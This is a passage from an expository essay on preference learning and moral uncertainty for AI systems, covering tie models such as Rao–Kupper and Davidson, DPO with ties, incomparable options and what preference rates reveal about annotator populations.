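People whom a decision does not affect can also change how the average view ranks the options. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show that when this background population is large enough, the average view ranks options almost as a critical-level view does. Adding someone raises the average if her welfare is above the existing average and lowers it if her welfare is below, so the existing average acts as the critical level. They argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

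A background population can increase the number of added people needed for the total view to determine the choice. Suppose the background population has an average welfare of 20, and the same agent is deciding whether to add people at 3. We again choose a scale on which one more unit of welfare for an existing person is worth the same on both views. The harm on the average view at first grows in proportion to the number of people added, just as the benefit on the total view does. The agent would add them only if they outnumbered the background population by more than 560 to 1. The total view still determines the choice if enough people are added, but the number needed may be very large.

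### Credences that change with the action

All the calculations so far use the same credence in an objective for every option. *Accounting for Context* drops this assumption. In its main example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin that may save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the right holds an unconscious patient.

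For each action and theory, the model assigns a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how well the theory can judge that action in the circumstances. One method multiplies the theory's original credence by this number, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Another takes the smaller of the original credence and this number before rescaling.

The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule that it must help people in immediate danger. It has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the left room. Every other combination of theory and room gets 1. Under the first method, the credence in utilitarianism falls to about 0.13 for the left room and stays at 0.6 for the right room.

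A second example shows how this can go wrong. The robot now has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that requires calculating the consequences of each act, and 0.4 in a two-level theory that uses rules where it has them and calculation elsewhere. The robot also has even less computing power than before, so it can't trust any of the calculations. Only the two-level theory's judgement of the right room needs no calculation, because its rule about saving lives applies there.

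| Theory | Value of left room | Credence for left room | Value of right room | Credence for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the robot chooses the room on the right. This violates the Pareto condition from Arrow's theorem, also called the weak Pareto principle. The room on the right has the higher average because its average is mostly made up of the two-level theory's values, which are higher than the other theory's for both rooms.

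Ordinary fixed credences cannot produce this result. When the credences are the same for both options, the difference in expected choiceworthiness is a weighted average of the differences within each theory. In the example, the left room is better by 1 under each theory, so its expected choiceworthiness is higher by exactly 1 whatever the credences are. Credences can even change with the circumstances from one decision to the next without causing a violation, provided that they are the same for every option in a given decision.

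*Accounting for Context* treats the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox and does not consider it a problem. In the best-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although women did about as well as men or better in most departments, mainly because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. But this comparison seems to suggest that the violation is a problem. Berkeley's overall rates were misleading about how departments treated women, and the departmental rates were a better guide. By analogy, the robot should trust the theories' unanimous ranking over the average.

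The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, they become 1 and 0, which are equivalent to the original values on an interval scale. The left room then wins by 1 to 0. Credences that vary by action therefore require the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit.

The robot's doubt about the blockade is a doubt about a fact, so there is a simpler way to handle it. Utilitarianism already deals with such doubts by weighing each possible consequence by its probability. A slow processor makes the robot's predictions less reliable, but it is not evidence that utilitarianism is false.

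## Human answers of "equal", "don't know" and "can't compare"

The rules for choosing under uncertainty take the rival objectives as given. When the objective is whatever a particular person wants, developers usually have to estimate it. A common method is to show the person two options at a time and ask which is better. People may instead answer that the options are equal, that they don't know which is better, or that they can't compare them. The developer then has to decide what the system should learn from each answer.

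### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a strength λ, which is a positive number, and predicts how often a person will pick option i over option j:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

An option with strength 3 beats an option with strength 1 in 75 per cent of comparisons. Reward models usually work with a score r, which is the natural logarithm of the strength. The prediction then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

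P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

For strengths of 3 and 1, the gap is about 1.1. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the predictions.

Suppose a patient prefers surgery to palliative care, and the model had given that answer a probability of 0.75. Training raises the score of surgery and lowers that of palliative care, in proportion to the 0.25 probability the model had given the other answer. If she had picked palliative care, the scores would have moved three times as far in the opposite direction. After many answers, the scores settle at the values that best predict her choices. In systems built on language models, a neural network computes each score from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

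The formula doesn't include a tie as a possible answer. If two options have the same score, it predicts that the person will pick each of them half the time.

### Early treatments of other answers

*Real-Time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010) allowed people to answer that they were indifferent between two options. Guillory and Bilmes (2011) worked on learning from unreliable answers, and later roboticists cite them for the point that people want to be able to say they are uncertain. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) built the user's uncertainty into a method for learning from comparisons.

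Researchers soon began to conflate equality with uncertainty. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes the "About Equal" button in several systems, including Guo and Sanner's, as a way for people "to express uncertainty". But someone who presses that button may be sure that the two options are equal.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) treated "equal" and "can't compare" differently in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which helped establish the method that developers now use for language models. They showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and computer games. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a preference for each clip, and dropped the pair from the data if the person couldn't compare the clips.

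Recording a tie as half a preference for each option pulls the two scores together. It also loses information, as happens with an uncertain ordering, because someone who calls two clips equal 100 times trains the same model as someone who picks each clip 50 times.

If a pair is left out of the data, the model still predicts a preference between the two options. Suppose a patient picks surgery over a drug in 90 per cent of comparisons and palliative care over the drug in 80 per cent, but always says that she can't compare surgery with palliative care. The two percentages give surgery a strength of 9, palliative care 4 and the drug 1, so the model predicts that she would pick surgery over palliative care with probability 9/13, or about 69 per cent.

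### Two models of ties

Statisticians had extended the Bradley–Terry formula to ties long before anyone trained a reward model. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot detect very small differences and declares a tie when the difference she perceives falls below a threshold. Their model has a tie parameter ν of 1 or more:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + νλⱼ)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λᵢλⱼ / ((λᵢ + νλⱼ)(λⱼ + νλᵢ))

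When ν is 1, ties are impossible and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. When ν is 3 and the options are equally strong, each wins with probability 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and they tie with probability 8/16, or 50 per cent. If ν is still 3 but the strengths are 3 and 1, the stronger option wins with probability 3/(3 + 3), or 50 per cent, the weaker wins with probability 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, and they tie with probability 24/60, or 40 per cent.

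Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement. In the Bradley–Terry model, an option that is three times as strong as another wins three times as often. Davidson wanted this to remain true once ties were possible, and he made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

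| Model | Strengths | Stronger (or first) wins | Weaker (or second) wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | none |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 1 and 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1 and 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3 and 1 | 75% | 25% | none |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 3 and 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 3 and 1 | 40.2% | 13.4% | 46.4% |

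In both models, ties become rare as the gap in strength grows. With strengths of 27 and 1, the Rao–Kupper model predicts a tie less than 9 per cent of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the two options are close in value, which is a reasonable inference from "equal" but not from "don't know". Suppose two answers to a medical question recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug, and an annotator has no idea which dose is safe. If she answers "don't know", she doesn't mean that the answers are about equally good, since one of the doses might kill the patient.

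### Asking a robot's user easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues wanted robots to ask questions that people can answer. A robot that is learning how fast to move might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two options. Volume removal, an established method of choosing questions, tends to produce such pairs. The researchers proved that a question with two identical options is ideal by the method's own criterion.

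They proposed maximising information gain instead:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own expected uncertainty about the answer

Suppose two options are equal under every objective the robot considers possible. The robot has one bit of uncertainty about which option the person will choose, but the person would choose at random, which is also one bit of uncertainty. The information gain is the difference between the two, which is zero. If half of the possible objectives clearly favour one option and half clearly favour the other, the robot is just as unsure but the person is not, so the gain is one bit.

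Fifteen people tried both methods with a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve tried them with a real robot. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by the other method. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, they could also tell the options apart more often with these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

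These people always had to choose. Only simulated users had an "About Equal" button, and they followed a formula equivalent to the Rao–Kupper model with ν at about 2.7. The button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. When the researchers discarded the "About Equal" answers, learning slowed in three of the four simulated tasks. This shows that such answers are useful if people give them for the reason the formula assumes, but not that people do so.

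### Ties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. The standard version uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so each comparison needs a winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often discard close pairs. The developers of Llama 3, for example, dropped pairs of similar answers before DPO.

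Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, and tested each model on translating Chinese and French into English and on summarising texts. For translation, they had a language model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations with an automatic measure of quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then for each text treated the pair with the smallest gap in score as tied.

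Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With the same pairs, the two extended versions did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original model. There is a mathematical reason they stayed closer. If people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the ideal DPO model keeps the relative odds of the two answers the same as in the original model, rather than making the answers equally likely.

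The researchers also tested whether the trained models could recognise ties among new Chinese–English translations. The table shows the results for the setting with the best overall accuracy. The Rao–Kupper formula classifies each pair as a win or a tie. The last column shows how much the score gaps vary among tied pairs, whose gaps should be near zero.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Standard deviation of gaps, tied pairs |
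|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The Davidson version, judged by its own formula, got 79.6 per cent of clear pairs and 67.9 per cent of tied pairs right.

The first row shows what can happen when developers discard close cases. The model was trained only on pairs with a clear winner, and it predicted clear winners even for tied pairs. The gaps on tied pairs average only 0.7, but they vary widely in both directions. A gap of 13 means the model is more than 99.999 per cent confident that one translation is preferred.

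Nobody in these experiments answered "equal", because automatic scores determined which pairs were ties. The comparison also puts ordinary DPO at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the researchers marked the slightly better member of each tied pair as the winner. Recording half a preference for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, would have tested more fairly whether ties need a special model.

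### "Equal" and "unsure" as one answer

Many annotators now report how much better one answer is, on a scale with a neutral middle. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train reward models on such scales. In earlier methods, engineers had to decide by hand how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one. The new method learns this from the data by dividing the gap between the two answers' scores into bands. The band around zero most naturally corresponds to the middle answer, the next band on either side to a slight preference, and so on. If the scale has only three levels and the bands are symmetrical, this is again the Rao–Kupper model.

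Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle option to mean that the annotator finds the responses approximately equal "or is unsure which one is better". Their method treats both cases as signs of a small gap between the responses' scores. An annotator who can't tell which response gives a safe dose and which gives a lethal one would therefore push the two scores together.

The researchers trained three language models on two sets of seven-level human ratings and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The best version of their method, with symmetrical bands, had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations, though some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.807 to 0.805. It was clearly better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the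 time. The best figures for older methods, which fitted the bands after training, were 16.1 and 48.7 per cent.

The new method ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Its errors were also smaller, with an average gap of 0.5 instead of 3.8. Part of this difference in size may be due to scale, because the method penalises wide bands, and narrow bands tend to keep the scores low.

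None of this tests whether the middle answer has the right meaning. In one experiment, researchers moved ratings up or down by one level in up to 100% of the training examples. The average score on one benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original ratings. This shift turns "equal or unsure" into a slight preference. If it changes the score so little, the benchmark can hardly show whether developers should treat "equal" and "unsure" differently.

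### Torn, ignorant or indifferent

Eckersley argues that a person who declines to choose may be torn between objectives that she cannot trade off, rather than indifferent or ignorant. A tie model cannot represent this. It has one score for each option, so a refusal to choose can only count as evidence that two scores are close.

The small-improvement test distinguishes some of these cases by checking whether a slightly better version of one option settles the choice. Suppose four patients compare surgery with palliative care, which costs £15,000 and gives seven fewer years of life. All four would prefer surgery to be cheaper. The hospital asks them to compare the two options at three different prices.

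| Patient | Surgery at £40,000 | Surgery at £35,000 | Surgery at £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values a year of life at exactly £25,000 ÷ 7 | equal | surgery | surgery |
| Values a year at about £3,214 and can't detect differences below £4,000 | equal | equal | surgery |
| Unsure whether a year is worth £2,000 or £5,000 | don't know | don't know | don't know |
| Torn: accepts every value from £2,000 to £5,000 | can't compare | can't compare | can't compare |

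If the hospital offers only one neutral button, all four patients press it at the first price. The first discount identifies the patient for whom the treatments were exactly equal. Identifying the second patient takes another discount, because the first improvement falls below that patient's threshold.

If a patient has a single score and a fixed threshold, two discounts that she notices are enough to let her separate palliative care from at least one of the surgeries. Otherwise, the cheapest and most expensive surgeries would both be within one threshold of palliative care, and so within two thresholds of each other. That is impossible, because she noticed each discount, so each was worth more than one threshold and together they were worth more than two. The Rao–Kupper model adds random noise to these comparisons, so in practice the hospital would need repeated answers.

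The test does not separate the last two patients, since no small discount settles the choice for either of them. Asking which treatment they would choose, instead of which is better, can sometimes help. The unsure patient might answer by averaging the two values. If she thinks them equally likely, she treats a year as worth £3,500, so she chooses palliative care when surgery costs £40,000 and surgery when it costs £35,000. The torn patient has no such average to use. But this works only if the unsure patient decides by averaging, and many people may not.

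Eckersley is right that being torn differs from being indifferent, and people's answers can reveal the difference. It is much harder to establish whether being torn also differs from being unsure about value. Eckersley's own second remedy, which gives each total ordering a probability, would classify the torn patient as unsure.

The distinction also affects which questions are easy. In Bıyık and colleagues' method, an ideal question has a clear answer under every possible objective, but the answer depends on the objective. Such a question is easy for a person with one settled objective, but it is the hardest question the robot could ask someone torn between those objectives. Participants in the study found the questions easy, but the researchers had first asked them to rank the features of the task to encourage consistent preferences. That may have settled some conflicts beforehand.

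### What happens when people must choose

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a torn person as having several utility functions. She selects every option offered that is best under at least one of these functions. If she selects two options, she is saying she can't compare them.

In their example with two functions, three options have these values:

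| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

Between 2.8 and 6.8, she selects only 6.8, which is better on both counts. Between 5.2 and 6.8, she selects both. A learning system receives only these selections and must infer the two functions from them. It starts with a probability distribution over possible pairs of functions and rules out pairs that don't fit the selections. It can recover only how each function ranks the options, because stretching a function without changing that ranking would produce the same selections.

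Benavoli and colleagues distinguish having several utility functions from limited discernment, where a person has a single utility function but can't detect small differences. Their model of limited discernment is the threshold model without noise. Both people decline to choose, but only the one with several utility functions would still decline if the differences were large and obvious.

However, the model readily treats options as incomparable. Option 6.8 beats option 5.2 by 0.37 on the first function and loses by 5.83 on the second, yet in the model the person can't compare them. Like Wang's ensemble, the model is more plausible if each function is already a reasonable way of weighing the objectives.

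The researchers then ask what such a person does if she has to pick one option. They assume that she combines her two functions with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and that she draws a new weight for every choice. The weights vary around her usual weight t. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which option x is ahead of option y on the two functions. If the weights do not vary too much, then approximately:

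P(she picks x) = Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability, and τ is the standard deviation of the weight. The top of the fraction is how far ahead x is at her usual weight, and the bottom is how much that lead varies from one choice to the next.

In the hospital example, each extra year of life counts for one point, and so does each £5,000 saved. Suppose a patient usually puts a weight of 0.4 on length of life, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Surgery scores 7 points more than palliative care on length of life and 5 points fewer on cost. At her usual weight, surgery is behind by 0.2 points overall, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so she picks it about 43 per cent of the time. If the hospital asks her twice, her two answers differ almost half the time. But she never picks the £70,000 drug over surgery, because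 surgery is better on both length of life and cost.

A system that assumes a single utility function would interpret this patient's choices as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues call her fully rational, since her choices waver only where her utility functions conflict. They show that interpreting her choices as mistakes also affects whether a machine defers to her. They conclude that current alignment methods, which usually force annotators to choose, are "flawed from the start".

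The result depends on her drawing a new weight each time. If she resolved the conflict once and kept the same weight, she would choose consistently, and a single utility function would describe her choices perfectly. Benavoli and colleagues say that other mechanisms also make rational people look erratic, but their argument here is a proof, and it would take experiments to find out how often real annotators behave this way. Some developers also don't force a choice. Christiano and colleagues offered both "equally good" and "unable to compare", and Afsharrad and colleagues used seven-level ratings with a neutral middle.

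Forced choices can even show that a person is torn, if she answers the same questions many times. Suppose the hospital cuts the price of surgery by £5,000. The patient always prefers the cheaper operation to the original one, but her chance of picking surgery over palliative care rises only from 43 to 64 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two percentages would predict that she picks the cheaper operation over the original only 70 per cent of the time, and no choice of scores can fit all three figures. This is the small-improvement test again, using choice frequencies instead of a button, but developers rarely ask one person the same question dozens of times.

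### What an "I can't compare" button would cost

A system that has to learn several utility functions, and how many there are, will probably need more answers than one that learns a single function. Benavoli and colleagues used 30 comparisons to learn one utility function and 100 selections to learn two. These were separate illustrations with different functions, so they do not show that a second function triples the amount of data needed.

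Individual answers can also contain more information. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, while a choice among three provides up to 1.58 bits. A definite answer also becomes more informative. In the model with two utility functions, picking x alone means x is better on both functions, not just on some weighted average.

The "I can't compare" button also loses information about which way the patient leans. When she had to choose, her 43 per cent showed that she leaned slightly towards palliative care. A developer who wants both pieces of information could ask her whether the options are comparable and then which one she would pick anyway, though this takes an extra click.

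If annotators press the button in 200 of 1,000 comparisons and the developer discards those answers, 800 remain. If the developer instead follows up each one with two small improvements, the annotators have to answer 400 more questions, or 40 per cent more work. Following up a random tenth of them would add only 40 questions and still give an estimate of how many of the 200 were ties. The figure of 200 is invented, but annotators would probably use the button often. When Dickerson and colleagues let people flip a coin between two kidney patients, people did so in most scenarios. Some annotators might also press the button to avoid thinking, and a developer would have trouble telling them from people who are really torn.

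Better questions could partly make up for this. Under a stopping rule derived by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot asks another question only if the information it expects from the best one available is worth at least the time and effort the question takes. A system that had learned which trade-offs a person can't make could apply the same rule and stop asking about them, because it could already predict her answer.

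In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reduce the number of questions in another way. Their robot learns from demonstrations, then identifies which features of the task the person paid too little attention to and asks only about those. It also explains to the person which features to focus on. In simulations, starting from this diagnosis beat the standard approach by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the diagnosis and the explanations each improved what the robot learned.

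The users still had to pick one of two options. Telling them to focus on a single feature makes the choice easier, because they no longer have to weigh it against the others. A person can say that she wants the robot to carry a knife further from her body without deciding how much extra time that is worth. If she is torn about that trade-off, the question doesn't cover it, and the robot will have to settle it some other way when it moves.

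## What a 60 per cent preference rate can mean

Suppose a developer shows 1,000 people two answers to a patient's question, a and b, and makes each of them pick the better one. Very different populations can produce the same 600 votes for a, so the votes alone don't show that a is better with probability 0.6. Eckersley's suggestion that a system could learn its uncertain ordering from many people's answers could be read as implying that they do.

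### Four populations with the same rate

- **Noisy judges.** Everyone prefers a but makes random mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.
- **Firm split.** 60 per cent of people always prefer a, and 40 per cent always prefer b.
- **Mostly indifferent.** 80 per cent of people think the answers are equally good and flip a coin. The other 20 per cent firmly prefer a.
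- **Shared doubt.** Everyone has seen the same inconclusive evidence, has a credence of 0.6 that a is better, and picks a 60 per cent of the time.

In the last population, people have to choose in proportion to their credence. If each person picked the answer they thought more likely to be better, all 1,000 would pick a.

| Population | Probability that a is better for a random person | Probability that b is better | Sensible next step |
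|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judges | 1 | 0 | Give everyone a |
| Firm split | 0.6 | 0.4 | Find out who prefers which |
| Mostly indifferent | 0.2 | 0 | Give everyone a |
| Shared doubt | 0.6 | 0.4 | Look for better evidence |

The figure of 0.6 is correct for two of the populations but means something different in each. In the firm split, it is the share of people who prefer one answer, and nobody is in doubt. With shared doubt, it is a credence that one answer is better, and whichever answer is better is better for everyone. Asking another 1,000 people would not settle which one that is, because they would have the same evidence, so the developer should ask a specialist instead.

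The same rate can even justify near certainty that a is better. Suppose each person has independent evidence that points to the better answer 60 per cent of the time, and the developer initially thinks both answers are equally likely to be better. If 60 of 100 people pick a, the odds that a is better are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or about 3,300 to 1. The rate alone does not show whether people's errors are independent.

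### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much a forced choice leaves open. They describe the answers to a question with three numbers:

- μ is the overall lean, or the share of people's preferences that favour a minus the share that favour b.
- τ measures lasting disagreement. Each person has an average answer between 1 (always a) and −1 (always b), and τ is the variance of these averages.
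- α is how often people would choose neither answer if they could.

They assume that people with no preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose. The rate for a is then (1 + μ)/2, so a rate of 60 per cent means that μ is 0.2. But α can be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|, which is 0.8 here, and τ can be anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ², which is 0.96 − α here.

Let m be a person's average answer and n the probability that she would choose neither. Then |m| is at most 1 − n, and so is m², because m² is never larger than |m|. Averaging these two inequalities over everyone gives the limits. Every combination within the limits is possible. τ is zero if everyone is alike, and it reaches its upper limit if each person always picks a, always picks b or always chooses neither. Mixtures of these two kinds of population give the values in between.

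Adding a "neither" button to the survey provides the missing value of α. Asking some people the same question twice provides the missing value of τ, which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes her answer | Would choose "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judges | 48% | 48% | 0% |
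| Firm split | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 48% | 40% | 80% |
| Shared doubt | 48% | 48% | 0% to 100% |

The model only partly covers the last row. People in shared doubt might all press the button but still lean towards a when they have to choose, so they would not pick the two options with equal probability.

Saravanan and colleagues also propose a rule for acting on these numbers. If α is above a threshold, the system asks for more information or abstains. Otherwise, it personalises its answers if τ is above a threshold, and treats the disagreement as noise if not. With the thresholds of 0.15 from their simulations, the system would ask the mostly indifferent population more questions. But nobody in that population prefers b, so the system could give everyone a without asking.

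In the simulations, the developer had 512 ordinary answers to each question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "neither" option. Only the combination of all three reliably identified the right action. The mathematical guarantee requires much more data. It takes about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with the "neither" option to reach 95 per cent confidence about a single question when α and τ are each 0.1 away from their thresholds. No real people took part, and real people remember their earlier answers. Someone who flipped a coin on Monday may repeat her answer on Tuesday and appear to have a firm preference.

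### Finding types of people

Developers usually ask about many pairs of responses, but if each person answers only once, the answers do not reveal what types of people there are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves this for a model in which each person scores responses by a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights differ from person to person, and even with infinitely many people, the choices do not determine how they vary across the population.

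The proof uses a population in which half the people have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If people in the first half pick a response with probability p, people in the second half pick it with probability 1 − p, so every response wins exactly half of its comparisons, whatever the weights are. The result is the same if all the weights are zero, meaning nobody cares about any of the features.

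By the same reasoning, the 40 per cent who prefer b in the firm split cancel out 40 per cent who prefer a. Replacing both groups with indifferent people gives the mostly indifferent population. If the two groups have exactly opposite weights, this replacement leaves the rate unchanged for every pair of responses, not just a and b.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the population wants answers as short as possible and the other half wants them as long as possible. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish this population from one that is indifferent to length. But when people choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, the divided population never picks the medium one, whereas the indifferent population picks it a third of the time.

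A 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues shows that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people, sufficiently varied options and some mild conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues report better results from training on choices among three responses than from training on pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe another solution, collecting two comparisons from each person and keeping them linked, which also identifies the types under mild conditions.

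A developer who has several answers from each person can train a separate language model for each type of person. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a method that estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, trains each type's model on everyone's answers weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps. If users' types are unknown when they use the system, a further procedure trains a single model that minimizes the worst-off type's loss. This would suit the firm split, but it would be pointless for noisy judges, who all want the same thing.

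### Averaging over hidden differences

Most developers still train a single reward model on everyone's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what such a model learns when something it cannot observe affects people's choices. This "hidden context", as they call it, might be who is answering, or whether the person was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

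A Bradley–Terry model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate, if it can give each response any score and is trained on unlimited data in which every pair of responses is compared equally often.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. For each response, the average win rate that the model predicts must equal the one in the data, since otherwise raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual one. They trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

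Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 point to each high-income student and 10 points to each low-income student. If 80 per cent of the students are high-income, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80 per cent of the preferences collected are against including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

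Random errors do not generally solve this problem, even though people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Suppose three quarters of people prefer a by 1.39 points, so they pick it 80 per cent of the time. The rest prefer b by 10 points and almost never pick a. The overall rate for a is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 per cent, yet its average score is 1.46 points lower than b's. The noisy judges also pick a 60 per cent of the time, but in their case a is ahead by 0.41 points.

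*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count. It finds that full feedback from each type of user would solve the problem. *The Sign Estimator* reports that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

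Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and honesty, and others had judged whether responses avoided going along with harmful requests. A helpful answer to a dangerous request scores well by one standard and badly by the other, so its range is wide. The method detected this conflict even though the data it used didn't record which standard each person had applied. When the researchers penalised responses with wide ranges, the model became much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

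This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict between two standards. It does not show that the estimated ranges are accurate in general, because they also depend on the method's assumptions about their shape.

Another option is to train several reward models so that the share of models preferring each response matches the share of people who prefer it. Halpern and colleagues describe such an ensemble. At a rate of 60 per cent, three out of five models might prefer a. This represents the firm split well, but noisy judges would produce the same ensemble, which would treat their mistakes as a minority view.

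### When one person answers every question

A preference rate can mislead even if nobody disagrees. Suppose one person compares two language models on 100 questions and prefers the first model's answer 60 times. If she prefers the first model's answers for their style and the second's because they avoid dangerous medical mistakes, she may well prefer the second model overall.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) turn this into an impossibility theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They assume that a developer's preferences over language models satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, including completeness and transitivity. The training data show which of two answers to the same prompt is better, but not by how much. No algorithm that uses only such data can choose the best available model for every combination of developer preferences and available models.

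The proof uses a case where the same comparisons fit different preferences over models. For example, one developer might value correcting a medical error at 100 and improving the style of two other answers at 0.2 each. Another might value the correction at 0.2 and each improvement in style at 100. Both prefer the corrected answer and the better-written ones, so their comparisons are identical. If one available model makes the correction and another improves the style, any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they value less.

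A defender of Bradley–Terry models could argue that choice frequencies measure strength of preference because people choose more consistently when the difference is larger. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes error-free answers. Whitfill and Slocum respond that people would almost always notice both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies would be nearly the same for both. Most datasets also include only one comparison per pair of answers, too few to estimate a frequency.

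One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. If people's value for money is linear and the data cover every prompt and pair of answers, training on these amounts finds the best model. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. The amount was high in one example where the worse answer was just an error message, and low in another where both answers correctly explained what a nuclear family is.

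A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the comparisons lack, but they still may not measure importance correctly, because the test also relied on what people said they would pay, and nobody had to spend real money. Whitfill and Slocum also report higher scores on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is more independent evidence.

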